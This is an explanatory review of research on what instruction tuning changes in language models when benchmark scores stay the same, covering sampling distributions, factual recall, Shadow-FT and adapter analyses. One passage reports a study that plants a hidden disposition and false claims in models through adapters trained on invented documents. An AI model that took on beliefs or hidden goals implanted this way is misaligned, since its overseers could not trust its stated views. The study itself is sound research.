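# Measuring what instruction tuning changes in a language model when benchmark scores stay the same

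## What instruction tuning is and what a benchmark score leaves open

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a language model to answer requests rather than just continue text. The developer takes a model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it on instructions paired with good responses. Developers mostly judge the result by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and on many benchmarks the score hardly changes. The model may still have changed in how it learns from later training, how it distributes probability across possible answers, what users can get it to do, or how it represents the world internally. Any two models that were trained differently but score alike may also differ in these ways.

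### From base model to assistant

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining sets the weights. The developer runs text through the model, looks at the probability it gave to the token that really came next, and adjusts the weights so that this probability rises. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is

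L = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token xₜ, given everything before it. With a base-2 logarithm the unit is the bit. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit per token; at 1/8 the loss is 3 bits, and at certainty it is zero. (Papers that use the natural logarithm report nats instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

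Pretraining produces a base model, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point along the way. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its base models went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material chosen for maths, code and question answering, then a shorter stage on long documents. For the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, these three stages took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about 9 days.

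A base model continues whatever text it receives, and the continuation may or may not be an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then runs on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. The model could already produce the fact, but it lacked the habit of giving it and then stopping.

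Post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, supplies such habits. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, usually counted only over the response. When the examples pair instructions with good responses, SFT is called instruction tuning. Preference training often follows. In the classic form described in *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), people label which responses they prefer, and the developer trains a separate reward model on those labels, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

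That last step is a case of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. The reward need not depend on human taste, since in maths and programming a short program can often check whether an answer is right. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Mellum2 model used only such tasks because errors in a learned reward model could otherwise overwhelm the training signal.

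Any of these stages can change all the weights or only a few. A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536, or 0.4% of that. Adapters take few resources to train and can be removed, which makes them convenient for experiments that put many models through the same extra training.

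The labels "base" and "instruct" are imprecise. A released model labeled "instruct" has often gone through preference training and RL as well. A base model may already have been trained on instructions. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, put instruction data and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for post-training. Comparing such a base model with its tuned version measures the effect of more instruction data rather than the effect of having any.

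### What a score is made of

A benchmark score is the average mark over a fixed set of questions. With n questions and a mark sᵢ for each, usually 1 or 0, the score is (1/n) · Σ sᵢ. It measures one behaviour under one prompt format. GSM8K, which is used constantly in this field, has 1,319 grade-school word problems in its test set and measures whether the final number is right. Prompt formats include zero-shot, where the model sees only the question; few-shot, where it first sees some worked examples; and chain-of-thought, where it writes out its reasoning before the answer.

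Models with very different weights can have the same benchmark score. A model can get 50 of 100 questions right in about 10²⁹ ways, one for each possible set of 50. Even two models that succeed on exactly the same questions can differ, because a multiple-choice mark depends only on which option has the highest probability. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.26 and the other three slightly lower probabilities earns the same point as a model that gives the right option 0.97. The score on n questions can take only n + 1 values, while the model has billions of weights, and a small change to the weights usually leaves every top answer the same. Some changes, such as renumbering a network's hidden units, don't affect any output, but many that preserve the score do affect what the model does on inputs outside the benchmark.

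*Reasoning-preserved Efficient Distillation of Large Language Models via Activation-aware Initialization* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones, compares two methods that each produced a model with 1.5 billion weights from the same 10 billion tokens. Both models scored 0.50 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, but on GSM8K, a test of math word problems, one scored 0.44 and the other 0.04. (The official release of the weaker model scores 0.21, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.) The paper also reports scores for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma3-4B. Both scored 0.58 on MMLU, but on GSM8K the base model scored 0.38 and the instruction-tuned model 0.76. The paper's explanation is that multiple choice requires only ranking a few candidates correctly, while a word problem requires intermediate results that stay distinct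 over many steps.

Running more benchmarks helps, but less than you might expect from their number. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that the scores of many models on 133 benchmarks form a table of roughly rank 2, so two numbers per model can predict much of it. Splitting an average into its parts can be more informative. On a machine-learning test in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well on recommender systems, but their scores differed widely on online and sequential learning.

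### How close base and tuned models come

The comparison is fair only if the prompt makes the task clear to the base model. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) therefore put worked examples in the base model's prompt. They instruction-tuned 90 models, starting from Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion weights) and Mistral 7B, and ranked the tasks by score for the tuned and base versions. The two rankings correlated significantly for all three starting models. Some scores were also close. On SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, the tuned version of Llama-2 13B scored 61.1 and the base model with examples 63.7. On StoryCloze, where the model picks the ending of a short story, they scored 81.6 and 82.1. The tuning data included neither of these tasks. It did include MNLI, on which the tuned version scored 73.9 and the base model 41.5.

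Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits what both the base and instruction-tuned models can do, and that the tuning data also has some influence. The correlation between the two models' scores across tasks is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because two quite different models would also tend to score low on the same hard tasks. They also tuned on only 20,000 examples and used no RL, so the conclusion does not extend to models with heavy post-training.

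A year later Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that the order of the two versions can depend on the prompt. They tested eight pairs, from 0.6 billion weights to a trillion, and reported pass@20, the share of problems for which at least one of 20 sampled answers is correct. These are their results on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting:

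| Model pair | Base, zero-shot | Tuned, zero-shot | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 | 84.8 | 83.3 | 85.8 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 90.1 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
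| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples, the base model scores higher than the instruction-tuned model in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.7 points. With eight examples, the base model scores higher in four pairs and the tuned model in the other four, and the base model's largest lead is 3.9 points.

The zero-shot columns don't measure how much reasoning was lost in tuning, because Munjal and colleagues tested the two versions differently. For the base models, they branched on the most likely first tokens and continued each branch, which gives 20 different attempts. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, a setting with almost no randomness, so the 20 attempts were probably near-copies. The tuned models also had to put their answers into a strict data format (JSON), while a small helper model extracted the base models' answers from free text. The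 test conditions evidently affected the scores, since the smallest tuned model scored 84.8 and the trillion-weight Kimi-K2 scored 67.6, and the small model is surely not better at arithmetic. The choice of grader also affects the gap between versions. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another.

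*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) compares four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on listing facts from memory, such as the area of a lake or the city where a person died. All the models went through one pipeline, with the same completion prompts and number of samples, so only the weights differed within each pair. The base version scored 0.085 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for two Gemma 3 models and 0.016 higher for Mistral-Nemo, while the difference for Gemma 2 27B was 0.000. The loss in recall seems to come from particular tuning runs rather than from instruction tuning in general.

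On 94 tasks about real-world statistics, however, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds the tuned version equal to or better than the base version in every model family tested. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that Qwen-3 base models are slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while tuned ones are much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depends on a sum. So neither version is better on every task, and a reported tie or gap means little unless the reader knows the format, the sampling and the grader.

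### The 2023 hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis, named in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is the standard statement of the idea that tuning changes little underneath. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (the paper's word for the training that follows) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, a few examples should be enough. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference training or RL, and asked people to compare its answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. People judged LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which was tuned from the same starting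 model on 52 times as many examples.

A preference study shows that a small amount of tuning can produce good answers, but it cannot show that more tuning does nothing further. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes much the same criticism of the early evidence. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the hypothesis never defined "knowledge" and "capabilities" precisely, and offers a formal version. Khalil and Mourad's results also raise a problem for the hypothesis. They repeatedly sampled answers from the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B about the areas of 100 places. The base model gave the right figure at least once for 95 places, and the tuned model for 69. They conclude that the tuned model forgot facts. That may be right, but sampling alone cannot establish it, because a fact that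 doesn't appear in a limited number of samples may still be in the weights and come back after a little retraining.

### Four kinds of latent property

A latent property is one that a model's ordinary benchmark scores do not show but another test can. Researchers in this field discuss four kinds.

A latent capability is something a model does not do by default but can do with the right prompt or very little further training. In experiments by Bigoulaeva and colleagues, for example, the base Llama-2 13B model scored 50.8 on StoryCloze, where guessing gives 50, when the prompt contained only the question. It scored 82.1 when the prompt also included worked examples.

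Plasticity is how well a model learns new tasks from further training. Suppose two models get the same score on a chemistry benchmark and are then trained on the same thousand examples of a programming language new to them. If only one can write working programs afterwards, that model was more plastic, a difference the chemistry benchmark did not measure.

Durability is how well an existing skill survives later training on something else. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports a possible example. Two versions of one model, one of which had already received extra midtraining, went through the same 20 steps of RL on a mixture of automatically checked tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the pass@8 score of the version without the extra midtraining fell from 46.1 to 39.3, while the other version's score rose from 44.9 to 46.1. The fall amounts to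 six of the 89 tasks in a single run, so the example illustrates durability but is only weak evidence that the extra midtraining helped.

The fourth kind is disposition, or how the model tends to behave. Two models may answer medical exam questions equally well, but one may abandon a correct answer as soon as a user insists on a wrong one.

One of two ways to look for such properties is the further-training test, which involves giving both models the same additional training and comparing how they change. It works best on matched models, whose scores on a stated benchmark agree within a margin fixed in advance, because then a higher starting score cannot explain the result. The training does not have to teach the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies RL with random rewards to checkpoints of one model, OLMo-2 7B, including 37 checkpoints in its maths test. Random rewards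 carry no information about which answers are right, so any gain must have another source, such as what the checkpoint already contained.

The other way is to compare the models directly, using either their outputs (many samples per question, or the probabilities themselves) or their internals, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Direct comparison doesn't change the models and usually takes less computation. But a difference in internals may have no effect on what the model does, and comparing outputs will miss a capability that neither model shows by default. A further-training test can reveal such a capability, though the experimenter then has to work out how much of it came from the extra training.

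## The spread of answers before and after instruction tuning

One direct way to compare a base model with its tuned version is to look at how each spreads probability over the possible answers. Some uses of language models depend on that spread. For example, social scientists sometimes use a model in place of survey respondents. They describe a person to it, ask a question, repeat this for many invented people and count the answers. The method assumes that each call works like a draw from the answers such people would give. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that this assumption mostly fails for instruction-tuned models.

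### Total variation distance

Jang and colleagues measure the error with the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) is the probability the model gives to answer x, and Q(x) is the probability it should give. Suppose a model has to choose fairly among five options, so each should get 0.2, but it gives one option 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each. The differences are 0.4 once and 0.1 four times, which add up to 0.8. The TV is half of that, 0.4, which means that 40% of the probability would have to move to other options to make the choice fair. TV ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common.

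The worst realistic score depends on the target. A model that always picks the same option has a TV of 0.8 on the fair five-way choice, but only 0.3 on a 70/30 choice if it always picks the likelier option. The scores are also somewhat noisy because Jang and colleagues estimate the model's probabilities from 200 separate calls. Even a perfect sampler would average about 0.06 on the five-way choice.

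### One answer, two hundred times

Jang and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, it answered B in all 200.

Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, cannot fix this. The log-probabilities of A and B differed by nearly 15 nats, which makes A more than two million times as likely as B. Sampling at temperature T divides that gap by T. A 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so T would have to be around 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

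The same model could describe the distributions well. Averaged over five targets, its TV was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call, and 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities or a list of 20 draws in a single call. However, the prompt stated the target, so the model had little to do but copy it. A test on 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys is more convincing because the model had to supply the distribution itself. Asking directly for the population's answers gave a TV of 0.22 from the real results, compared with 0.46 from counting the answers of 100 simulated people.

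GPT-4o has no public base version, so Jang and colleagues turned to three open model families to see what tuning contributes. The five targets were a fair choice among the numbers 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven five-way choices. These are the mean TVs:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
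| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

The tuned Qwen model answered with almost no randomness. A model that always gave the most likely option would score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 on the five targets, and Qwen's scores match these to two decimal places.

The base models are also poor samplers, so tuning made an existing weakness worse on most targets. Jang and colleagues count a TV above 0.20 as a failure, and all three base models failed both uneven five-way targets, with scores from 0.30 to 0.37. In one clear exception to the pattern, the tuned Llama model did better than its base version on the 70/30 choice, scoring 0.02 compared with 0.15.

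### Is it the instruction tuning?

OLMo-2 is an open model family with a released checkpoint for every stage of post-training, so we can see where the error grows. The mean TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after direct preference optimization (DPO, a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model) and 0.442 after RL. Each stage starts from the previous one, so we can't infer from these figures what DPO or RL would do alone. The effect doesn't require RL from human preferences, since it also appears in the Mistral model, whose developers describe its tuning as SFT without that stage.

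Extra training does not necessarily harm sampling, even in large amounts. To check whether it could explain the rise, Jang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of further tokens, mostly not instructions. Its mean TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

A second problem is the prompt. The base models saw three worked examples and the tuned models saw a plain request in their chat format, so some of the gap could be due to the format. To remove this difference, Jang and colleagues subtracted the base weights from the tuned weights and added the result back to the base model in portions:

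θ(α) = θ_base + α · (θ_tuned − θ_base)

At α = 0 this is the base model, at α = 1 it is the released tuned model, and at 1.25 it goes past the released model in the same direction. Every version received the same three-example prompt. These are the mean TVs:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
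| Qwen2.5, base to instruct | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

This is the study's best evidence that the weights matter, because only they change along a row. It also suggests that the first comparison overstated the effect for Qwen, whose gap is 0.26 here and was 0.34 with different prompts. It would be useful to compare these results with a random change to the weights of the same size, since the steep rise past α = 1 could partly be due to general damage to the model.

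Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, reached a similar result without sampling. Ansari calculated the probability of each whole number from 1 to N by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that spell it by the probability that the model then stops, and adding the results for its ordinary spellings. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned one was further from uniform on a request for a random number from 1 to 30. The smallest rise in TV was from 0.145 to 0.260 (SmolLM2-1.7B) and the largest was from 0.135 to 0.966 (Gemma 3 4B), where the maximum is 0.967. The tuned Gemma model gave 17 a probability of almost exactly 1, though the base model had not favoured it. In general, the base model's most probable number was a poor predictor of the tuned model's.

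The steady climb in OLMo-2 is one of several patterns, because how much each stage of post-training contributes depends on the recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports how much 16 outputs per prompt differed in meaning on 15 tasks, for checkpoints of Olmo 3, OLMo-2's successor. In the version trained to reason before answering, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and the later stages changed little. The version that answers directly started from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, and further SFT on more varied data restored some diversity, leaving a loss of 38%. DPO then removed another 23% of the base model's diversity. Models trained with RL directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity.

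Some of the narrowing is improvement, because a model's outputs become less diverse when it stops making varied mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions and 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

### Four pairs of models recalling facts

The spread of answers also matters for questions that have one right answer, because it determines whether repeated attempts will find it. Khalil and Mourad, whose four pairs of models showed different losses in factual recall, built their pipeline for a competition that allowed no retrieval and no fine-tuning. The prompt contained several completed statements, such as the areas of known lakes, followed by an unfinished one. The model completed it 64 to 256 times, and the pipeline kept only answers that recurred often enough. For Gemma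 3 12B, for example, the base version scored 0.60 and the tuned version 0.52. (For Gemma 3 27B, Khalil and Mourad also report a larger gap of 0.116, but that compares the base model on completion prompts with the tuned model in a separate chat pipeline, so it includes the effect of the method.)

Khalil and Mourad's smaller test, on the areas of 100 places, gives some idea of why the loss varies. They put each question in several wordings, drew 8 to 12 samples and accepted any figure within 5% of the truth. They then computed "voted" accuracy, the share of places for which the most common answer was right, and the "ceiling", the share for which at least one sample was right. No method of choosing among the samples can score above it. The ceiling is a form of pass@k, which researchers also use to predict gains from RL.

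| Model | Voted, base | Voted, tuned | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned | Loss in the full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.085 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.000 |

In the Gemma 3 models, many right answers disappeared from the samples altogether. In the other two models they mostly still appeared, and a pipeline that draws many samples and sets its own thresholds could still use them. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B are the same size and one generation apart, which fits the view that the loss comes from particular tuning runs. Khalil and Mourad don't identify which part of Gemma 3's post-training was responsible, and four pairs are too few to work it out. The ceilings are also a slightly uncertain comparison of the weights,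 because Khalil and Mourad label the tuned ceilings as chat results in their table but discuss them as completion results in the text.

A lower ceiling could be the same narrowing that Jang and colleagues measured. If the base model gives the correct area of a place a probability of 0.2, ten samples will include it 89% of the time. If tuning moves most of that probability to a wrong answer and leaves 0.01 on the correct one, ten samples will include it only 10% of the time, even though it is still more probable than a great many other figures. But narrowing alone would usually leave the most common answer unchanged, whereas voted accuracy in Gemma 3 27B fell from 0.88 to 0.58, so tuning also changed the most common answer for many places.

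### What one answer per question leaves out

A typical benchmark takes one response per question and compares it with an answer key. Answering 17 to a request for a random number from 1 to 30 is a problem only if the model does it every time, which a single response can't show. The two Gemma 3 4B models tied at 0.58 on MMLU, but the TV distance between them is close to the maximum.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), models that scored higher on a public leaderboard tended to do worse at tasks that require unpredictability. One task was a game of hide and seek against a program that always searched the model's most likely hiding place. A player hiding at random would win about 86% of rounds. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B won 75.5%, and Meta's instruction-tuned version won 31%.

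A one-answer factual test detects when the top answer changes from right to wrong, provided that it asks about the affected facts. But it gives the same zero to a model that produces the right answer in three samples out of ten and to one that never produces it. Multiple-choice tests can miss the loss of a right answer because they list it among the options. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions. Its score on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer, fell from 65.0 to 44.0, while its score on the non-medical part of MMLU rose from 64.8 to 65.5.

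### Lost facts and facts out of reach

The areas missing from the tuned Gemma model's samples may still be stored in its weights. Chen and colleagues looked for such facts in their own model by examining 300 TriviaQA questions that it answered correctly only before medical training. In 77% of these cases the main fault was the format or length of the answer, and adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of them. However, that was narrow training on one subject rather than general instruction tuning. Worked examples evidently weren't enough for Gemma 3, since the full pipeline already put them in every prompt, so formatting is unlikely to explain the whole loss there.

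Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use a more careful behavioural test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They count a fact as stored if the model can usually supply it when given the passage that precedes it in Wikipedia, a setup that resembles pretraining. They count it as known only if the model usually answers each of four differently phrased questions about it. By these criteria, the strongest models they tested, including GPT-5, stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out reasoning. Applied to the Gemma 3 pairs, the test could show that some of the missing areas are still stored, but it could not prove that the rest are gone, because another prompt might bring them out.

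Evidence from inside the models somewhat favours the view that tuning blocks access to knowledge rather than erasing it. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) copied internal states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one, to find which positions and layers affect the model's judgement of whether the statement is true. The resulting maps for base and tuned Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset, and states copied from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned one. But most of the statements were simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and similar maps don't establish that the tuned model still knows the area of an obscure lake. Experiments on reasoning models have used further training to separate lost from suppressed ability more convincingly.

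## The same further training given to a base model and its instruction-tuned version

After giving a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same further training, an experimenter can compare their final scores, how much each score improved, or how the training changed their weights. Published experiments make different comparisons, which explains some of their disagreement.

### Learning on the base model, using the result in the tuned one

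Someone who wants to adapt a model to new data usually starts from the instruction-tuned version. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, found that this often brings little and sometimes does harm. Their alternative is to train the base model on the new data, subtract its original weights to isolate the change, and add that change to the tuned model:

W_I⁺ = W_I + (Tune(W_B) − W_B)

Here W_B and W_I are the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models, and Tune is any training method. Ordinary fine-tuning would give Tune(W_I) instead. Both methods take the same compute and produce a modified instruction-tuned model, so they differ only in which model the change was learned on.

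The addition makes sense only if the two models have the same structure and similar weights. Wu and colleagues measure the gap between them as

σ = Σ|W_B − W_I| / (Σ|W_B| + Σ|W_I|)

The reported gap for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.016 in one place and 0.018 in another, so it is under 2%. But the denominator includes both models' weights, so the average difference is between 3% and 4% of the average weight. The small gap makes the transfer possible, but it can't explain why the transfer would help, because if closeness were all that mattered, training either version would produce nearly the same change.

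In the main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained on 2,000 examples from a general instruction dataset and tested on 19 benchmarks of maths, code and reasoning. These are some of the average scores, which combine full training and LoRA:

| Model | Untouched tuned model | Trained directly | Shadow-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.0 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
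| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8 | 56.0 | 56.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51.5 | 44.6 | 52.6 |
| Falcon3-10B | 57.0 | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| Yi-6B | 21.5 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

Shadow-FT did better than direct training in all but two of the 13 text models tested, Falcon3-10B and Yi-6B. Its gains over the untouched model are mostly small, and much of its advantage over direct training comes from avoiding drops in score. With LoRA, for example, direct training lowered Qwen3-4B's average on three coding benchmarks from 66.4 to 59.6, while Shadow-FT raised it to 69.7.

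Some of the larger gains are also fragile. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on programming data, Shadow-FT raised its maths average from 74.5 to 77.4. Most of that rise came from solving five more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, which raised the score on that contest from 20.0 to 36.7.

Wu and colleagues' results show that a change learned on the base model usually damages the tuned model's existing skills less than a change learned on the tuned model itself. They don't show that the base model learned more than the tuned one, because Wu and colleagues don't report the trained base model's own scores.

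### Less damage, or just less learning?

A transferred change might do less damage simply because it has less effect of any kind. Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *GIFT*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 medical questions from the MedMCQA dataset. On MedMCQA's own test questions, direct training scored slightly higher than Shadow-FT (57.9 against 55.9), and the untouched tuned model scored 57.4. On MedQA, a different medical test, direct training lowered the score from 55.2 to 50.0, while Shadow-FT raised it to 65.6.

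The maths results for Shadow-FT also suggest that avoiding damage is its more dependable benefit. After training on 2,000 worked solutions, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five maths benchmarks fell from 41.3 to 21.2 with direct training and to 38.0 with Shadow-FT. For Llama-3.1-8B, direct training lowered the average from 16.8 to 8.9, and Shadow-FT raised it to 18.0.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) measured the learning and the damage separately. The researchers trained adapters on invented documents about an AI model with a hidden concern for animal welfare, starting from different checkpoints of OLMo-3-32B, and added each adapter to the final instruction-tuned model. To measure damage, they asked the model to choose between pairs of items and calculated how decisive its preferences were, with 0 meaning random choice. The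 model scored 61.3 without an adapter, 63.4 with one trained on a checkpoint from before instruction tuning, and between 31.9 and 44.2 with those trained on later checkpoints. Most ordinary benchmark scores hardly changed.

However, the intended behaviour was also weaker with the early adapter. The model scored 42.4 out of 100 for showing it, compared with 57.0 when the final model was trained directly.

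To check whether weaker learning explained the difference, Nutter and colleagues taught Qwen3-14B five false claims in another experiment. They stopped direct training early, when the model believed the claims about as strongly as the model with the transferred change (84.2 and 81.8 out of 100). The directly trained model's average on capability tests fell from 78.9 to 66.3, while the other model still scored 78.1. The directly trained model's preferences were also much less decisive (33.1 compared with 60.1). So weaker learning can't explain all of the benefit, at least for this model and these claims.

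### Final scores when both versions train

Other experiments train each version and test it directly, without transferring weights between models. *Intern-S1* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory's report on a scientific model, describes one such comparison, made while the developers were deciding which version of an existing open model to build on. They fine-tuned both versions of a small model, with and without continued pretraining first, and the instruction-tuned version scored higher only on coding. They suggest that its post-training had added new coding skill, while in other subjects it had only brought out skills the base model already had. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

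The developers also worried that the tuned version's narrower output would limit later RL, which needs varied attempts to learn from. They measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads probability over more possible next tokens. On a set of maths problems, entropy was 0.19 for the base model and 0.15 for the instruction-tuned model after continued pretraining. They judged from experience, rather than from a direct comparison, that adjusting the RL settings could usually make up for a gap of this size.

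A direct comparison under RL comes from Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering*. The models learned to infer what a user wanted from a question and then answer it. Another language model graded the answers against criteria for each user, both during training and in the final test. In an appendix, Amirizaniani and colleagues write that the instruction-tuned versions started with higher rewards, learned faster and finished about 2% ahead on average. Their main results give a different picture:

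| Model | Tuned, before RL | Base, before RL | Tuned, after RL | Base, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.383 | 0.416 | 0.450 | 0.457 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.579 | 0.575 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.519 | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.607 |

After RL, the base model is ahead in two of the three pairs. It may also be ahead in the third, because the same paper elsewhere reports 0.585 for the base Gemma model. The safest conclusion is that the versions finished close together and that their order is uncertain. Format could explain the tuned versions' head start described in the appendix. During RL the models had to put their guesses and answers inside particular tags, and the tuned versions may have learned to do this sooner. The scores before RL, however, come from a prompt without those tags.

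Base models do not always catch up with instruction-tuned ones. *PEARL* (2026) describes using RL to train language models to turn written problems into mathematical optimization models. The method worked when applied directly to instruction-tuned models, but Qwen3-8B-Base performed poorly and its training was unstable. The paper concludes that a base model first needs SFT to learn the required format. RL can reinforce only answers that the model sometimes produces, so a model that rarely produces a usable answer has little to learn from.

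Comparing gains can favor a different model than comparing final scores. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and the post-trained Qwen3-8B on the same solutions to programming problems, written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The base model improved, while the post-trained model fell from 18.75 to 8.73 on OJBench, a set of contest problems. The reported gaps imply that the base model still finished slightly lower, at about 7.3.

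A starting score depends on the test as well as the model. Munjal and colleagues found that base and tuned models scored similarly on GSM8K with worked examples, but on Math-500 the base version of Llama3-3B scored 29.0 and the tuned version 67.2. If gains were measured on Math-500, that base model would have far more room to improve than the tuned version.

### What an adapter adds to each version

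Training might also work differently inside the two versions even when their scores rise by similar amounts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, examined this by splitting what a LoRA adapter does into two parts. At a given layer, the network multiplies a list of numbers z(x), computed from the input x, by a weight matrix. The adapter changes that matrix by ΔW, so it adds ΔW z(x) to the result. If μ is the average of z(x) over many inputs, then

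ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and the second depends on the input. Gröger and colleagues trained adapters on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, then kept only the first term. On average, 85% of the gain in accuracy remained in three base models and 87% in 14 instruction-tuned models. When they kept only the second term, 59% remained in the base models and 63% in the instruction-tuned models. The percentages add up to more than 100 because either term alone can produce much of the gain.

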